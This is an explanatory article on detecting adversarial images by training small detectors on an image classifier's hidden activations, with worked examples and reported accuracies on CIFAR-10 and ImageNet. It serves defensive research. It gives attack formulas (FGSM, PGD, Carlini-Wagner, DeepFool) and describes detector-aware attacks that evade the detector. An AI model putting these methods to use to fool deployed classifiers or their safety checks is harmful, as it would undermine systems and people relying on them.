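# Detecting adversarial images from a classifier's hidden activations with small learned detectors

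## What is an adversarial image, and what does a detector have to decide?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. People usually don't notice the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding faint changes that made AlexNet, then a leading image network, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The weakness persists in much newer systems. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used largely the same methods that work on older classifiers to attack CLIP-style vision-language models (VLMs), which score an image against written descriptions.

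Much of the research on defences tries to make the classifier harder to fool. Detection instead leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second model to separate adversarial images from clean ones, which nobody has altered to fool the classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an early detector of this kind, a small network that takes the classifier's hidden activations as input.

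### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

A classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the chain as

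F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁

where F₁ acts on the image and each later layer acts on the output of the one before. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights learned in training, adds an offset, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations.

*Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) attacks an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network whose last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, outputs 512 activations per image. A final linear step turns these into ten logits, the raw scores of the ten classes. The logit of class k is wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector of penultimate activations, wₖ holds the weights for class k, and bₖ is an offset. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating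 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. Since softmax keeps the order of the logits, an attacker succeeds as soon as a wrong class's logit rises above the right class's.

An activation detector is a small yes/no classifier that takes hidden activations, often h itself, as its input.

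### The perturbation budget

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial image by way of two classifiers, the network and a human annotator. The alteration changes the network's label and leaves the human's label as it was. Nobody can ask a human about every candidate image during an attack, so in practice researchers cap the size of the alteration instead. That cap is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it means little without the norm that measures it. Two norms dominate:

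- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change to each value, add up the squares, take the root. It permits a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere.

Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

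Budgets in different papers are easy to misread because they use different norms and pixel scales. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far allow an L∞ change of 8/255 in some tests and an L2 change of 3.0 in others. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7, so the L2 budget is much looser there. Metzen and colleagues use L2 budgets of 20 to 80, but they measure on the 0–255 scale. Their 80 is about 0.31 on the 0–1 scale, roughly a tenth of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 3.0.

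### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only multiplication. Take a single unit that computes a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.1. The attacker moves every value by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move adds about 0.001 to the sum, and all of them push the same way:

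3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 3.

In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the L∞ size of the alteration stays at ε.

The damage comes from the agreement between the signs. If the attacker raised or lowered each pixel at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about √3,072 × 0.001, or 0.055, which is about 55 times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues saw this contrast on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

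Researchers dispute how far this explains deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to many pixels to add up in the same way. Tanay and Griffin objected, as Metzen and colleagues report, that the unit's ordinary input also grows with the number of pixels, and that one can construct classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Later measurements also count against the linear explanation. A deep network with the usual activation functions is made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original and altered images lie on different pieces, with more breaks between them than along a random direction.

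Small changes can be enough to flip a classifier's output, however that dispute is resolved. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for convolutional networks with random weights, a single step along the gradient very probably flips the output. The size of the step is on the order of the image's L2 length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For 3,072 values, that is about 2% of the image's length, up to a constant. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover trained networks.

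### Four standard attacks

All the attacks below use the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that loss. J(x, y) denotes a loss that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y of image x a low probability.

The **fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

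x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the sum from the previous section with the gradient in place of the weights. The method needs one backward pass through the network, and Carlini and Wagner point out that it is designed for speed rather than for the smallest possible change.

The **basic iterative method (BIM)** repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and clips the result back into the budget each time. **Projected gradient descent (PGD)**, still a standard test, is essentially the same procedure, commonly run from random starting points inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme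 outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The **Carlini-Wagner attack (CW)** searches for a small alteration δ that produces the wrong label, rather than doing the most harm within a fixed budget. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is a function of the logits that drops to zero or below only when the attack has succeeded. A search over the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but CW succeeded against it every time.

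**DeepFool** also looks for a minimal change. It approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces around the current image, moves the image to the nearest surface, and repeats until the label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports alterations about five times smaller on average than FGSM's.

FGSM is the weakest of the four attacks. Steinberg and Munro ran three of them on the test images that their network had classified correctly. FGSM with an L∞ budget of 3/255 reduced accuracy to 21.13%, while ten steps of BIM with the same budget reduced it to 0.61%. CW reduced it to 0.07%, but that figure is not quite comparable because CW had no L∞ budget and they had set it to push images well past the class boundary.

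For a detector, an attack's strength also depends on how hard the altered images are to spot. Metzen and colleagues judged the attacks on both counts together and again rated FGSM weak, the iterative method intermediate, and DeepFool relatively strong.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each image a suspicion score. In Metzen and colleagues' design, the score runs from 0 to 1 and is interpreted as the probability that the image is adversarial. Someone must choose a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores at or above it. A flag does not recover the correct label, so the system can reject the image without giving an answer, as in *Learning to Verify*, or pass it to a person. Metzen and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that asks a human to verify someone's identity.

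A defender can set the threshold using only clean images, which helps because the defender does not know what attacks will arrive. In the method described in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), the defender scores clean images held back from training, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 2%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 2% of those images exceed. The false-alarm rate on new images will be close to the target but seldom equal to it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed for 5% with a separate threshold for each predicted class and measured average rates between 5.13% and 5.55% on three datasets.

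The usual measures of a detector all follow from how the scores fall. Here is an invented detector, run on 100 clean images and 100 adversarial images, every one of which fools the classifier:

| Suspicion score | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 25 | 15 |
| below 0.1 | 70 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 5 clean images and 80 adversarial ones.

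- **Accuracy on a balanced set** is the share of correct verdicts when half the images are clean and half adversarial: (95 + 80) / 200 = 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags: 5 / 100 = 5%.
- **Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate** is the share of adversarial images that it flags once the threshold has been set to allow that many false alarms. It is 80% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings false positives down to 1% and the detection rate down to 50%.
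- **Bypass rate** is the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepts as clean: 20 / 100 = 20% at the threshold of 0.5.
- **AUC**, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The adversarial image is in the higher band in 8,850 of them and shares a band with the clean one in 895. Counting the ties as half, the AUC is about 0.93.

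An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score adversarial images as cleaner than clean ones. AUC can overstate how good a detector is because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all clean images. The invented detector has an AUC of 0.93 even though it misses half the attacks at the strict threshold.

The word "successful" in the definition of bypass rate matters because a detection rate that includes failed attacks partly measures the ability to spot those failures. Steinberg and Munro counted every altered image as adversarial, whether or not it had fooled the network, and about a fifth of their FGSM images had not.

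### Static and detector-aware attacks

A static attack is designed to fool only the protected classifier. FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW and DeepFool are static in their ordinary form because their formulas don't include a detector. The attacker may not need access to the protected classifier, because alterations made for one network often fool another. In Steinberg and Munro's experiment, CW images cut the average accuracy of 1,024 separately trained networks of the same design to 5.86%.

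A detector-aware attack tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. Metzen and colleagues, who call this a dynamic adversary, built one by changing what the iterative method maximises. In place of the classifier's loss alone they used a blend,

(1 − σ) · J_classifier + σ · J_detector

where J_detector is large when the detector gives the image a low probability of being adversarial, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the effort goes into evading it. At σ = 0 the attack is static. Near σ = 1 the attacker can satisfy the formula by leaving the image untouched, since an unaltered image seldom raises suspicion. Metzen and colleagues therefore left out images that did not cause a misclassification when they tested the detector against this attack.

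An attacker who tries to fool the detector as well as the classifier needs to know more. Metzen and colleagues assume this attacker has access to the detector and its gradients. They note that this is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because a system often has to show users the classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output internal. A detector's accuracy on static attacks measures how well it works against an opponent who does not know the detector exists, or does not try to get past it.

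## How is a detector built on penultimate activations, and why can it work?

To build an activation detector, a defender attacks their own classifier, records its hidden activations on the clean and the altered images, and trains a small second model to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The idea goes back to Li and Li's *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016). They summarised each convolutional layer's output with simple statistics, such as the largest and smallest values, and trained a chain of small classifiers on them, one per layer. Several groups published variants in the first half of 2017. Metzen and colleagues attached a small neural network to a single layer. Other methods were less similar to Li and Li's. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier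 itself an extra class for adversarial inputs, which required retraining it. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network on the images themselves instead of on activations, and it distinguished clean from adversarial images with over 99% accuracy on three datasets. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, fitted a logistic regression to two scores computed from the network.

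*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) reports that the penultimate layer has since become the usual one to read. Armenta hoped to improve on it with a "knowledge matrix", a table that breaks each logit down into the contributions of individual pixel values. But in a test with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, penultimate activations gave better results than the matrix with five of six detectors and on all 16 attacks.

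The documentation for the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes a ready-made "BinaryActivationDetector" in the *art.defences.detector.evasion* module. The user supplies a trained classifier, a design for the detector, the name of a layer and labelled training images. Most of the possible mistakes involve the training images.

### The recipe

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze its weights. Its accuracy on ordinary images stays exactly as it was, and activations recorded once remain valid.
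2. Run an attack on images that the classifier labels correctly. An attacker has no reason to alter an image that the classifier already gets wrong, as Feinman and colleagues point out.
3. Put each clean image and its altered twin through the classifier, and record the penultimate activations h of both. In an 18-layer network of the kind described earlier, that gives 512 numbers per image.
4. Label the clean recordings 0 and the adversarial ones 1.
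5. Train the detector on the labelled recordings.
6. Test it on pairs of images that it has never seen.
7. Choose a threshold using clean images that played no part in training.

In step 5, the detector turns each h into a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is adversarial. Training adjusts the detector's weights to minimise the binary cross-entropy,

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

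where N is the number of recordings, yᵢ is the 0 or 1 label of recording i, and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms survives for any given image. If an image is adversarial, its loss is −log p, which is 0.11 when the detector gives p = 0.9 and 4.6 when it gives p = 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than hesitant ones. A detector that answers 0.5 every time has a loss of 0.69, so training has achieved something only once the loss on unseen images falls below that.

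Half of the training images are adversarial, so p is a true probability only when half of the incoming images are adversarial too. That is rare in real systems, so p works better as a suspicion score than as a probability.

An altered image is almost identical to its original, so both must go on the same side of the split in step 6. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector would be tested on a photograph it had effectively already been trained on, and its score would no longer predict how it handles new ones. Steinberg and Munro kept each pair together, training on 90% of the pairs and testing on the other 10%.

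A classifier may respond differently to images it was trained on, so a detector trained only on those images could mistake unfamiliar clean images for adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on 45,000 of the classifier's own training images. Steinberg and Munro avoided this problem by using the classifier's test images, but that left them with only about 9,200 pairs.

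Vashagh and Razavi-Far divide the data more carefully. Their second model is a full-sized network that takes the image as input, but the same division would suit an activation detector. They split the labelled images into four parts of 20%, 50%, 15% and 15%. The classifier trains on the first two parts and the second model on the 50% part. They use one 15% part to pick the best version of the second model and the other only to set a threshold for each predicted class, at the score that 5% of the clean images in that class exceed. On CIFAR-10 the threshold part has 7,500 images, or roughly 750 per predicted class, so each threshold depends on the 37 or so highest-scoring images. A 1% threshold would depend on only seven or eight, which is weak support for a claim about the false-alarm rate.

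### One layer of weights or two

The simplest detector is a logistic regression:

p = σ(v·h + a), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A linear detector on 512 activations has 513 parameters: 512 weights in the vector v and one offset a. It places a flat boundary through activation space and flags every image whose activations fall on one side.

A linear detector fails when attacks can shift the same combination of activations either up or down. Suppose this combination stays near zero for clean images, but attacks push it to +5 or −5. No single flat boundary can separate the clean images from both groups of altered images. A hidden layer solves this with two units, one that responds to large positive values and one that responds to large negative values, and the detector adds their outputs.

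Steinberg and Munro gave their detectors one hidden layer of 100 units, each of which replaces negative values with zero. The parameters are easy to count:

- 512 × 100 = 51,200 weights from the activations to the hidden units
- 100 offsets, one per hidden unit
- 100 weights from the hidden units to the output
- 1 offset for the output

The detector has 51,401 parameters in total, about 0.5% of the 11,173,962 in the 18-layer image network. Running it also takes little extra computation, because the classifier already computes h to label the image.

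### Traps in the training data

Attack programs treat pixel values as continuous, but ordinary image files store only whole numbers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that an attacker must therefore convert a fractional adversarial image into a valid one before a real system can read it, which changes the image. This hardly matters for large alterations, and Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely spoils a fast gradient sign attack that moves pixels by 10% of their range. Their own attack makes much smaller changes, so they round every image before counting a success and, if needed, repair the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

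If a defender doesn't round the adversarial images to 256 levels, the detector trains on images that an ordinary image file can't store exactly, and some of them would stop fooling the classifier once saved. The detector could also score very well by spotting a difference that won't exist in use, because only the clean images would have pixel values that are all exact multiples of 1/255. The risk is greatest for a detector that reads pixels, but the difference could also affect the activations. Steinberg and Munro clipped each altered image to the valid range and rounded it to 256 levels.

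Researchers disagree about whether to keep failed attacks, which are altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. Steinberg and Munro kept them. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, removed the eight failures among 1,000 images from one of their attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) excludes failures by definition, so the only altered images in its training set are those that changed a correct label. It also trains a separate detector for each predicted class. The detector for cats, for example, only has to distinguish genuine cats from other things that the classifier has labeled as cats.

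If failed attacks stay in the training set, the detector learns to spot tampering whether or not it fooled the classifier, which may suit someone who wants to know that an attack is under way. If they are removed, it learns to spot tampering that caused a misclassification, which suits someone who wants to reject as few correctly labelled images as possible. The difference is slight with a strong attack, since few attempts fail.

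A detector trained only on untouched and adversarial images may also learn to flag any disturbance, including the grain of a cheap camera. To prevent this, Feinman and colleagues added noisy images to the clean class. For attacks that change every pixel a little, they added random noise with the same average L2 size. For attacks that push a few pixels to their extremes, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels.

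Most training sets also leave out clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Steinberg and Munro's classifier mislabels about 8% of clean test images. A detector trained only on examples that start from correctly classified images never sees such images, so we can't assume it will treat them as clean. Carrara and colleagues collected 999 of them and counted them as images to reject, because the classifier's label was wrong anyway.

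### What the label leaves out

A classifier can confidently label an image "dog" even when the image's activations h don't resemble those of real dog images, because the final step, which computes the label from h, discards most of the information in h.

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. For classes j and k, the difference is

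zⱼ − zₖ = (wⱼ − wₖ)·h + (bⱼ − bₖ)

With ten classes, nine such differences determine all the rest. They involve nine vectors of the form wⱼ − wₖ, and moving h at right angles to all nine leaves every probability unchanged. In a space of 512 dimensions, at least 512 − 9 = 503 independent directions have this property. Movement in these directions is undetectable from the probabilities alone, but a detector that takes h as input can use it.

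A smaller invented example shows how this helps. A classifier has three penultimate activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit equals h₁, the dog logit equals h₂, and h₃ has a weight of zero in both.

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Probability of dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | cat |
| Clean dog | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | dog |
| Altered cat | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.88 | dog |

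The altered cat and the clean dog have the same logits, so a detector can't distinguish them from the classifier's output, but a logistic regression on the activations can. With the rule p = σ(4h₃ − 5.6), the two clean images score about 0.01 and the altered cat scores 0.99.

Li and Li provide the best evidence that some attacks, though not necessarily all, leave traces in unused directions. They recorded activations from the first fully connected layer of VGG, a large image network, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 adversarial images. They then applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Along the two highest-ranked directions, the adversarial images lay in the middle of the clean ones and were indistinguishable from them. Along directions far down the ranking, where clean images hardly vary, some adversarial images lay 5 or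 10 standard deviations from the average. A classifier trained on these low-ranked directions exceeded 99% accuracy.

Li and Li abandoned that classifier because the low-ranked directions contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the traces there and still fool the network. In the invented example, an attacker who reduced h₃ to 0.3 would produce exactly the same activations as the clean dog image, and no detector reading that layer could tell the two apart. Unused directions are informative because the attack does not need them, but for the same reason an attacker can remove the evidence in them.

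They also found that adversarial images differ from clean ones in the overall level of their logits, which the softmax cancels out. A clean image had on average about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one adversarial image in a hundred had any. The network still gave the adversarial images high probabilities because the logits of all the other classes had fallen even further, so the winning class can have a high probability even when its logit is low.

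A detector that depends on such details is specific to one set of weights. Armenta stresses that one can reorder or rescale a network's hidden units without changing what it computes. In the example, swapping h₁ and h₃ and adjusting the final weights to match would leave every label the same, but the detector would be reading the wrong number.

### Why attacks leave traces

Metzen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that builds on work by Tanay and Griffin. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers picture them as a thin curved sheet, called the data manifold, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A classifier learns its boundaries from images on the sheet, and little prevents a boundary from running close to the sheet and nearly parallel to it. The shortest way across such a boundary is to leave the sheet.

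A two-dimensional example shows why such a detector can work. Suppose clean images vary widely in x but stay within 0.001 of zero in y, and the classifier labels an image "dog" when x + 100y is positive. An image at x = 2, y = 0 is then labeled "dog". To change that label, an attacker can stay among the clean images and lower x by 2, or leave them and lower y by slightly more than 0.02. The change in y is only about a hundredth as large, but it puts the image about 20 times further from zero in y than any clean image, so a detector that measures y will catch it.

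On this account the detector only needs to recognise images that have left the sheet in the direction of a nearby boundary, not every kind of strange image. Metzen and colleagues suggest that it can learn those directions from its adversarial training examples. A small model can do so only if attacks push images in consistent directions, and they might not, since many different alterations can fool the same network. Metzen and colleagues take their detector's success as evidence that the attacks they tried are regular enough, which is a reasonable inference, but only for those attacks.

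*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) supports the geometric picture. As the alterations grew, adversarial images moved away from the data manifold more than they moved along it. The deepest layers best separated adversarial images from clean ones.

That last finding fits a second explanation, in which alterations grow on their way through the network as many small changes add up. By the penultimate layer the effect cannot be small, however faint the change to the pixels. To make class k overtake class j, the attacker must close the gap between their logits, and so must move h by at least

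(zⱼ − zₖ) / ‖wⱼ − wₖ‖

For the clean cat above, the gap is 2 and the minimum distance is 2/√2, or about 1.4. The altered cat moved by about 3.6.

Growth alone doesn't make an attack detectable, though. The movement required for the attack to succeed carries the activations towards those of real dogs, where they look normal. The attack becomes detectable when the activations also move in ways it didn't require. Attacks aren't always easier to detect in deeper layers, since Metzen and colleagues got their best results on several attacks from a middle layer.

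Carrara and colleagues give a reason to expect an adversarial image's hidden activations not to match its label. Standard attacks are designed to change the final label, without regard to the layers before it. The altered image also still looks like the original, and images that look alike tend to have similar hidden activations, so the activations should keep some features of the original class. A cat image altered to be labelled "dog" would then have activations that partly resemble a cat's and match neither class well.

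*SafetyNet* (2017) similarly hypothesizes that adversarial images produce patterns of late-layer activations that natural images don't. To detect these patterns, it reduces each unit in a late layer to a coarse code, in the simplest case on or off. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarial images do fool ordinarily trained networks by producing novel activations.

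Feinman and colleagues measured how common the mismatch is. For each image, they estimated how densely the penultimate activations of clean training images from the predicted class surround its own. On CIFAR-10, the altered image lay in a sparser region than its original in 70% of cases for the fast gradient sign method, and in 99% for an iterative attack that continued well past the class boundary. Random noise of equal size usually had less effect.

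Their second measurement shows how much a trace can depend on the attack. They ran the network 50 times on each image, switching off a random set of units each time, and recorded how much the output varied. When the iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images gave more variable outputs than their originals. When the attack continued past the boundary, only 4% did. A detector that had learned to flag unstable outputs would therefore have scored most of the second group as less suspicious than their originals.

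### Adversarial images need not be unusual

All these explanations assume that an adversarial image is abnormal in some way, but it need not be. A classifier that is right 92% of the time gets 8% of ordinary images wrong, so an image can be both normal and misclassified, and an attacker needs to reach only one such image. This undercuts Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial images must be abnormal because the classifier would label them correctly if they followed the same distribution as the training data. Even when adversarial and normal images do follow different distributions, it may not be possible to tell which one a single image came from. Grosse and colleagues' own statistical test needed a batch of around 50 adversarial images to detect the difference reliably, which is why they added the extra class for judging images one at a time.

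Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, but that some are harder to detect than others. An altered image is easy to detect if it ends up far from the clean images of its new class. If it ends up close to them, it may be near the class boundary or in a "pocket", a small region that the classifier mislabels even though genuine examples surround it. Feinman and colleagues expect images in a pocket to be very difficult to detect.

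Some evidence suggests that such closeness is common. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) plotted the internal representations of clean and adversarial images, found that the two groups overlap within each label, and concluded that distance-based methods can hardly tell them apart. But the plot had only two dimensions, and Li and Li's images also overlapped in the two leading directions while differing sharply in others. Overlap in a two-dimensional plot is a problem for a detector that measures plain distance, because the directions with the most variation dominate the measurement. It is less of a problem for a trained detector, which can give a large weight to a direction in which clean images barely vary.

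A detector may have less to find if the classifier has been adversarially trained, which means it was trained on altered images with their correct labels to make it harder to fool. According to *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacks that still succeed after this training no longer produce novel activations and instead mimic those of normal images. An attacker with enough gradient queries can also deliberately make adversarial images look "even 'more benign' than natural images" to a detector, according to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019).

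An adversarial image is defined only by a small change and a wrong label, so its activations need not look unusual. They do when an attack disturbs them more than it needs to, which depends on the attack, its strength and how the classifier was trained. Detecting one attack on one network shows only that this attack leaves traces in that network, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately for each attack.

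## How accurate is such a detector, and what does that mean in use?

A small detector that reads one network's penultimate activations can correctly classify about four in five images when it has been trained on the attack it faces. In 2021, Steinberg and Munro measured accuracies of 79% to 87% on balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy fell as low as 60% on attacks that the detector had not been trained on. Other detectors of the same period did better on some attacks, and one classified about 95% of images correctly. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false in a system that rarely receives adversarial images.

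### Three attacks on CIFAR-10

Steinberg and Munro attacked a single CIFAR-10 classifier, an 18-layer network that labelled 91.95% of the test images correctly. They also trained 1,024 other networks of the same design from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 92.22%. To check an image, they pass it through one or more of these other networks, never the attacked one, and give the detector the resulting 512 penultimate-layer activations.

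Steinberg and Munro trained the detectors with the default settings of scikit-learn, a common software library, so tuning might raise the figures. They ran 100 trials of each experiment, each with a new random split of the image pairs and a new random choice of networks. Each trial used about 920 pairs for testing, and accuracy typically varied by one or two percentage points between trials.

The table gives the average accuracy with one network, followed by the accuracy with ten.

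| Detector trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on BIM | Tested on CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0% → 89.2% | 73.5% → 79.9% | 63.7% → 66.1% |
| BIM | 76.6% → 83.9% | 78.8% → 86.4% | 77.0% → 84.0% |
| CW | 60.0% → 60.1% | 69.1% → 72.7% | 87.0% → 93.7% |

The highest figure in every column is where the training and test attacks match. Detectors transfer worst between FGSM and CW, doing poorly in both directions. Training on BIM gives the most even results, with at least 76.6% on all three attacks. Steinberg and Munro warn that this may come from the settings they chose for each attack rather than from BIM itself.

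Steinberg and Munro's paper has two slips in how it reports these results. It gives the number of attacked images as 9,195 in some places and 9,125 in others. The right number must be 9,195, because the attacked network classified 91.95% of 10,000 test images correctly. The paper also labels the table of these results "unit-wise", its name for a method that takes one activation from each network. The table's rows are numbers of detectors, so the results belong to the "model-wise" method, which gives each network its own detector.

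### Extra networks or extra detectors?

With ten networks, the system trains one detector per network and averages their scores. Averaging ten detectors might help even if they all read the same network, so Steinberg and Munro ran a control with ten detectors that read a single network and differed only in their random starting weights.

On CW images, a single detector scored 87.0%, ten detectors on one network scored 88.3%, and ten detectors on ten networks scored 93.7%. Using ten detectors instead of one added about 1.3 points, and spreading them across ten networks added another 5.4. The pattern is the same when detectors train and test on FGSM (81.9%, 83.6% and 89.2%) or on BIM (78.8%, 80.5% and 86.4%).

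Adding networks did not help detectors that were trained on CW images and tested on FGSM images. Ten such detectors scored 60.1% with ten networks and 60.2% with one. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from network to network, so these detectors probably all made the same mistake of relying on a trace of CW that FGSM images don't contain.

In the unit-wise method, a single detector reads one randomly chosen activation from each of many networks. The control reads the same number of activations from one network. These are the results for detectors that trained and tested on CW:

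| Number of activations | All from one network | One from each network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| 512 | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| 1,024 | – | 94.1% |

The last row has no control because a single network has only 512 penultimate activations. Even eight randomly chosen activations beat guessing by 18 points, so the traces of this attack must be spread widely across the layer. Taking 512 activations, each from a different network, works better than using one whole layer, perhaps because activations within a network are partly redundant.

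These methods require a lot of computation, though. The unit-wise method needs 1,024 networks to reach 94.1%, while the model-wise method reaches 93.7% with ten. Even the model-wise method runs ten additional networks of 11 million parameters on every image.

### The effect of reading a different network

The detectors read activations from networks that were not attacked directly, so detection accuracy depends partly on how well each attack transfers to those networks. On average, the networks mislabelled 38% of the FGSM images, 59% of the BIM images and 94% of the CW images. These figures slightly overstate transfer, because the networks would have mislabelled a few of the images without any attack.

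CW transferred so well because Steinberg and Munro raised the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong class must outscore the others, from 0 to 100. The 87% is therefore a result for a very forceful version of CW.

Transfer does not fully explain the detector's accuracy. A detector that recognised only the altered images that fooled the network it reads would catch 38% of the FGSM images, so even with no false alarms its accuracy would be (100 + 38) / 2 = 69%. Its actual accuracy was 82%, so it must also have recognised many altered images that the network still labelled correctly. BIM images also transferred better than FGSM images, but detectors were slightly less accurate on them, possibly because FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full 3/255, while BIM can make smaller changes.

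A detector that used the protected classifier's own activations would be exposed to each attack at full strength and might do better, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

### Larger images and fainter attacks

Rounds, Kingsland and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Artifacts*, moved from CIFAR-10 to the much larger photographs of ImageNet and read every activation layer instead of one. Their "probe" condenses each layer's output to between 8 and 32 numbers, depending on the version, and a second network classifies the combined result. In the most powerful version, that network is MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier that receives the numbers arranged in a grid, like pixels. Rounds and colleagues trained the detector on several attacks at once.

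This detector is much larger than Steinberg and Munro's, which has about 51,000 parameters. According to the *Supplementary Information* (2020) to their paper, its versions have between 1.6 and 7.3 million trainable parameters and read between 91 and 216 layers. The MobileNet version adds 7 million parameters to Xception, an image network with about 21 million. Extra capacity helped only in some forms. The MobileNet version detected the faintest attack better than the simpler versions did, but adding a second ordinary layer brought no improvement.

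Rounds and colleagues report detection rates at fixed false-positive rates, which are more useful to a defender than accuracy on a balanced set. These are the rates for the MobileNet version on Xception:

| False-positive rate | FGSM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 46% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 75% | 65% |

DeepFool is hard to detect because it changes images so little. On Xception, it changed each pixel value by an average of 0.10 steps on a 255-step scale, compared with 1.59 for CW and 1.96 for FGSM. On ResNet-50, another image network, the average change was only 0.024 steps, and the detector did no better than guessing. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so on average at least 97% of the values in those images did not change.

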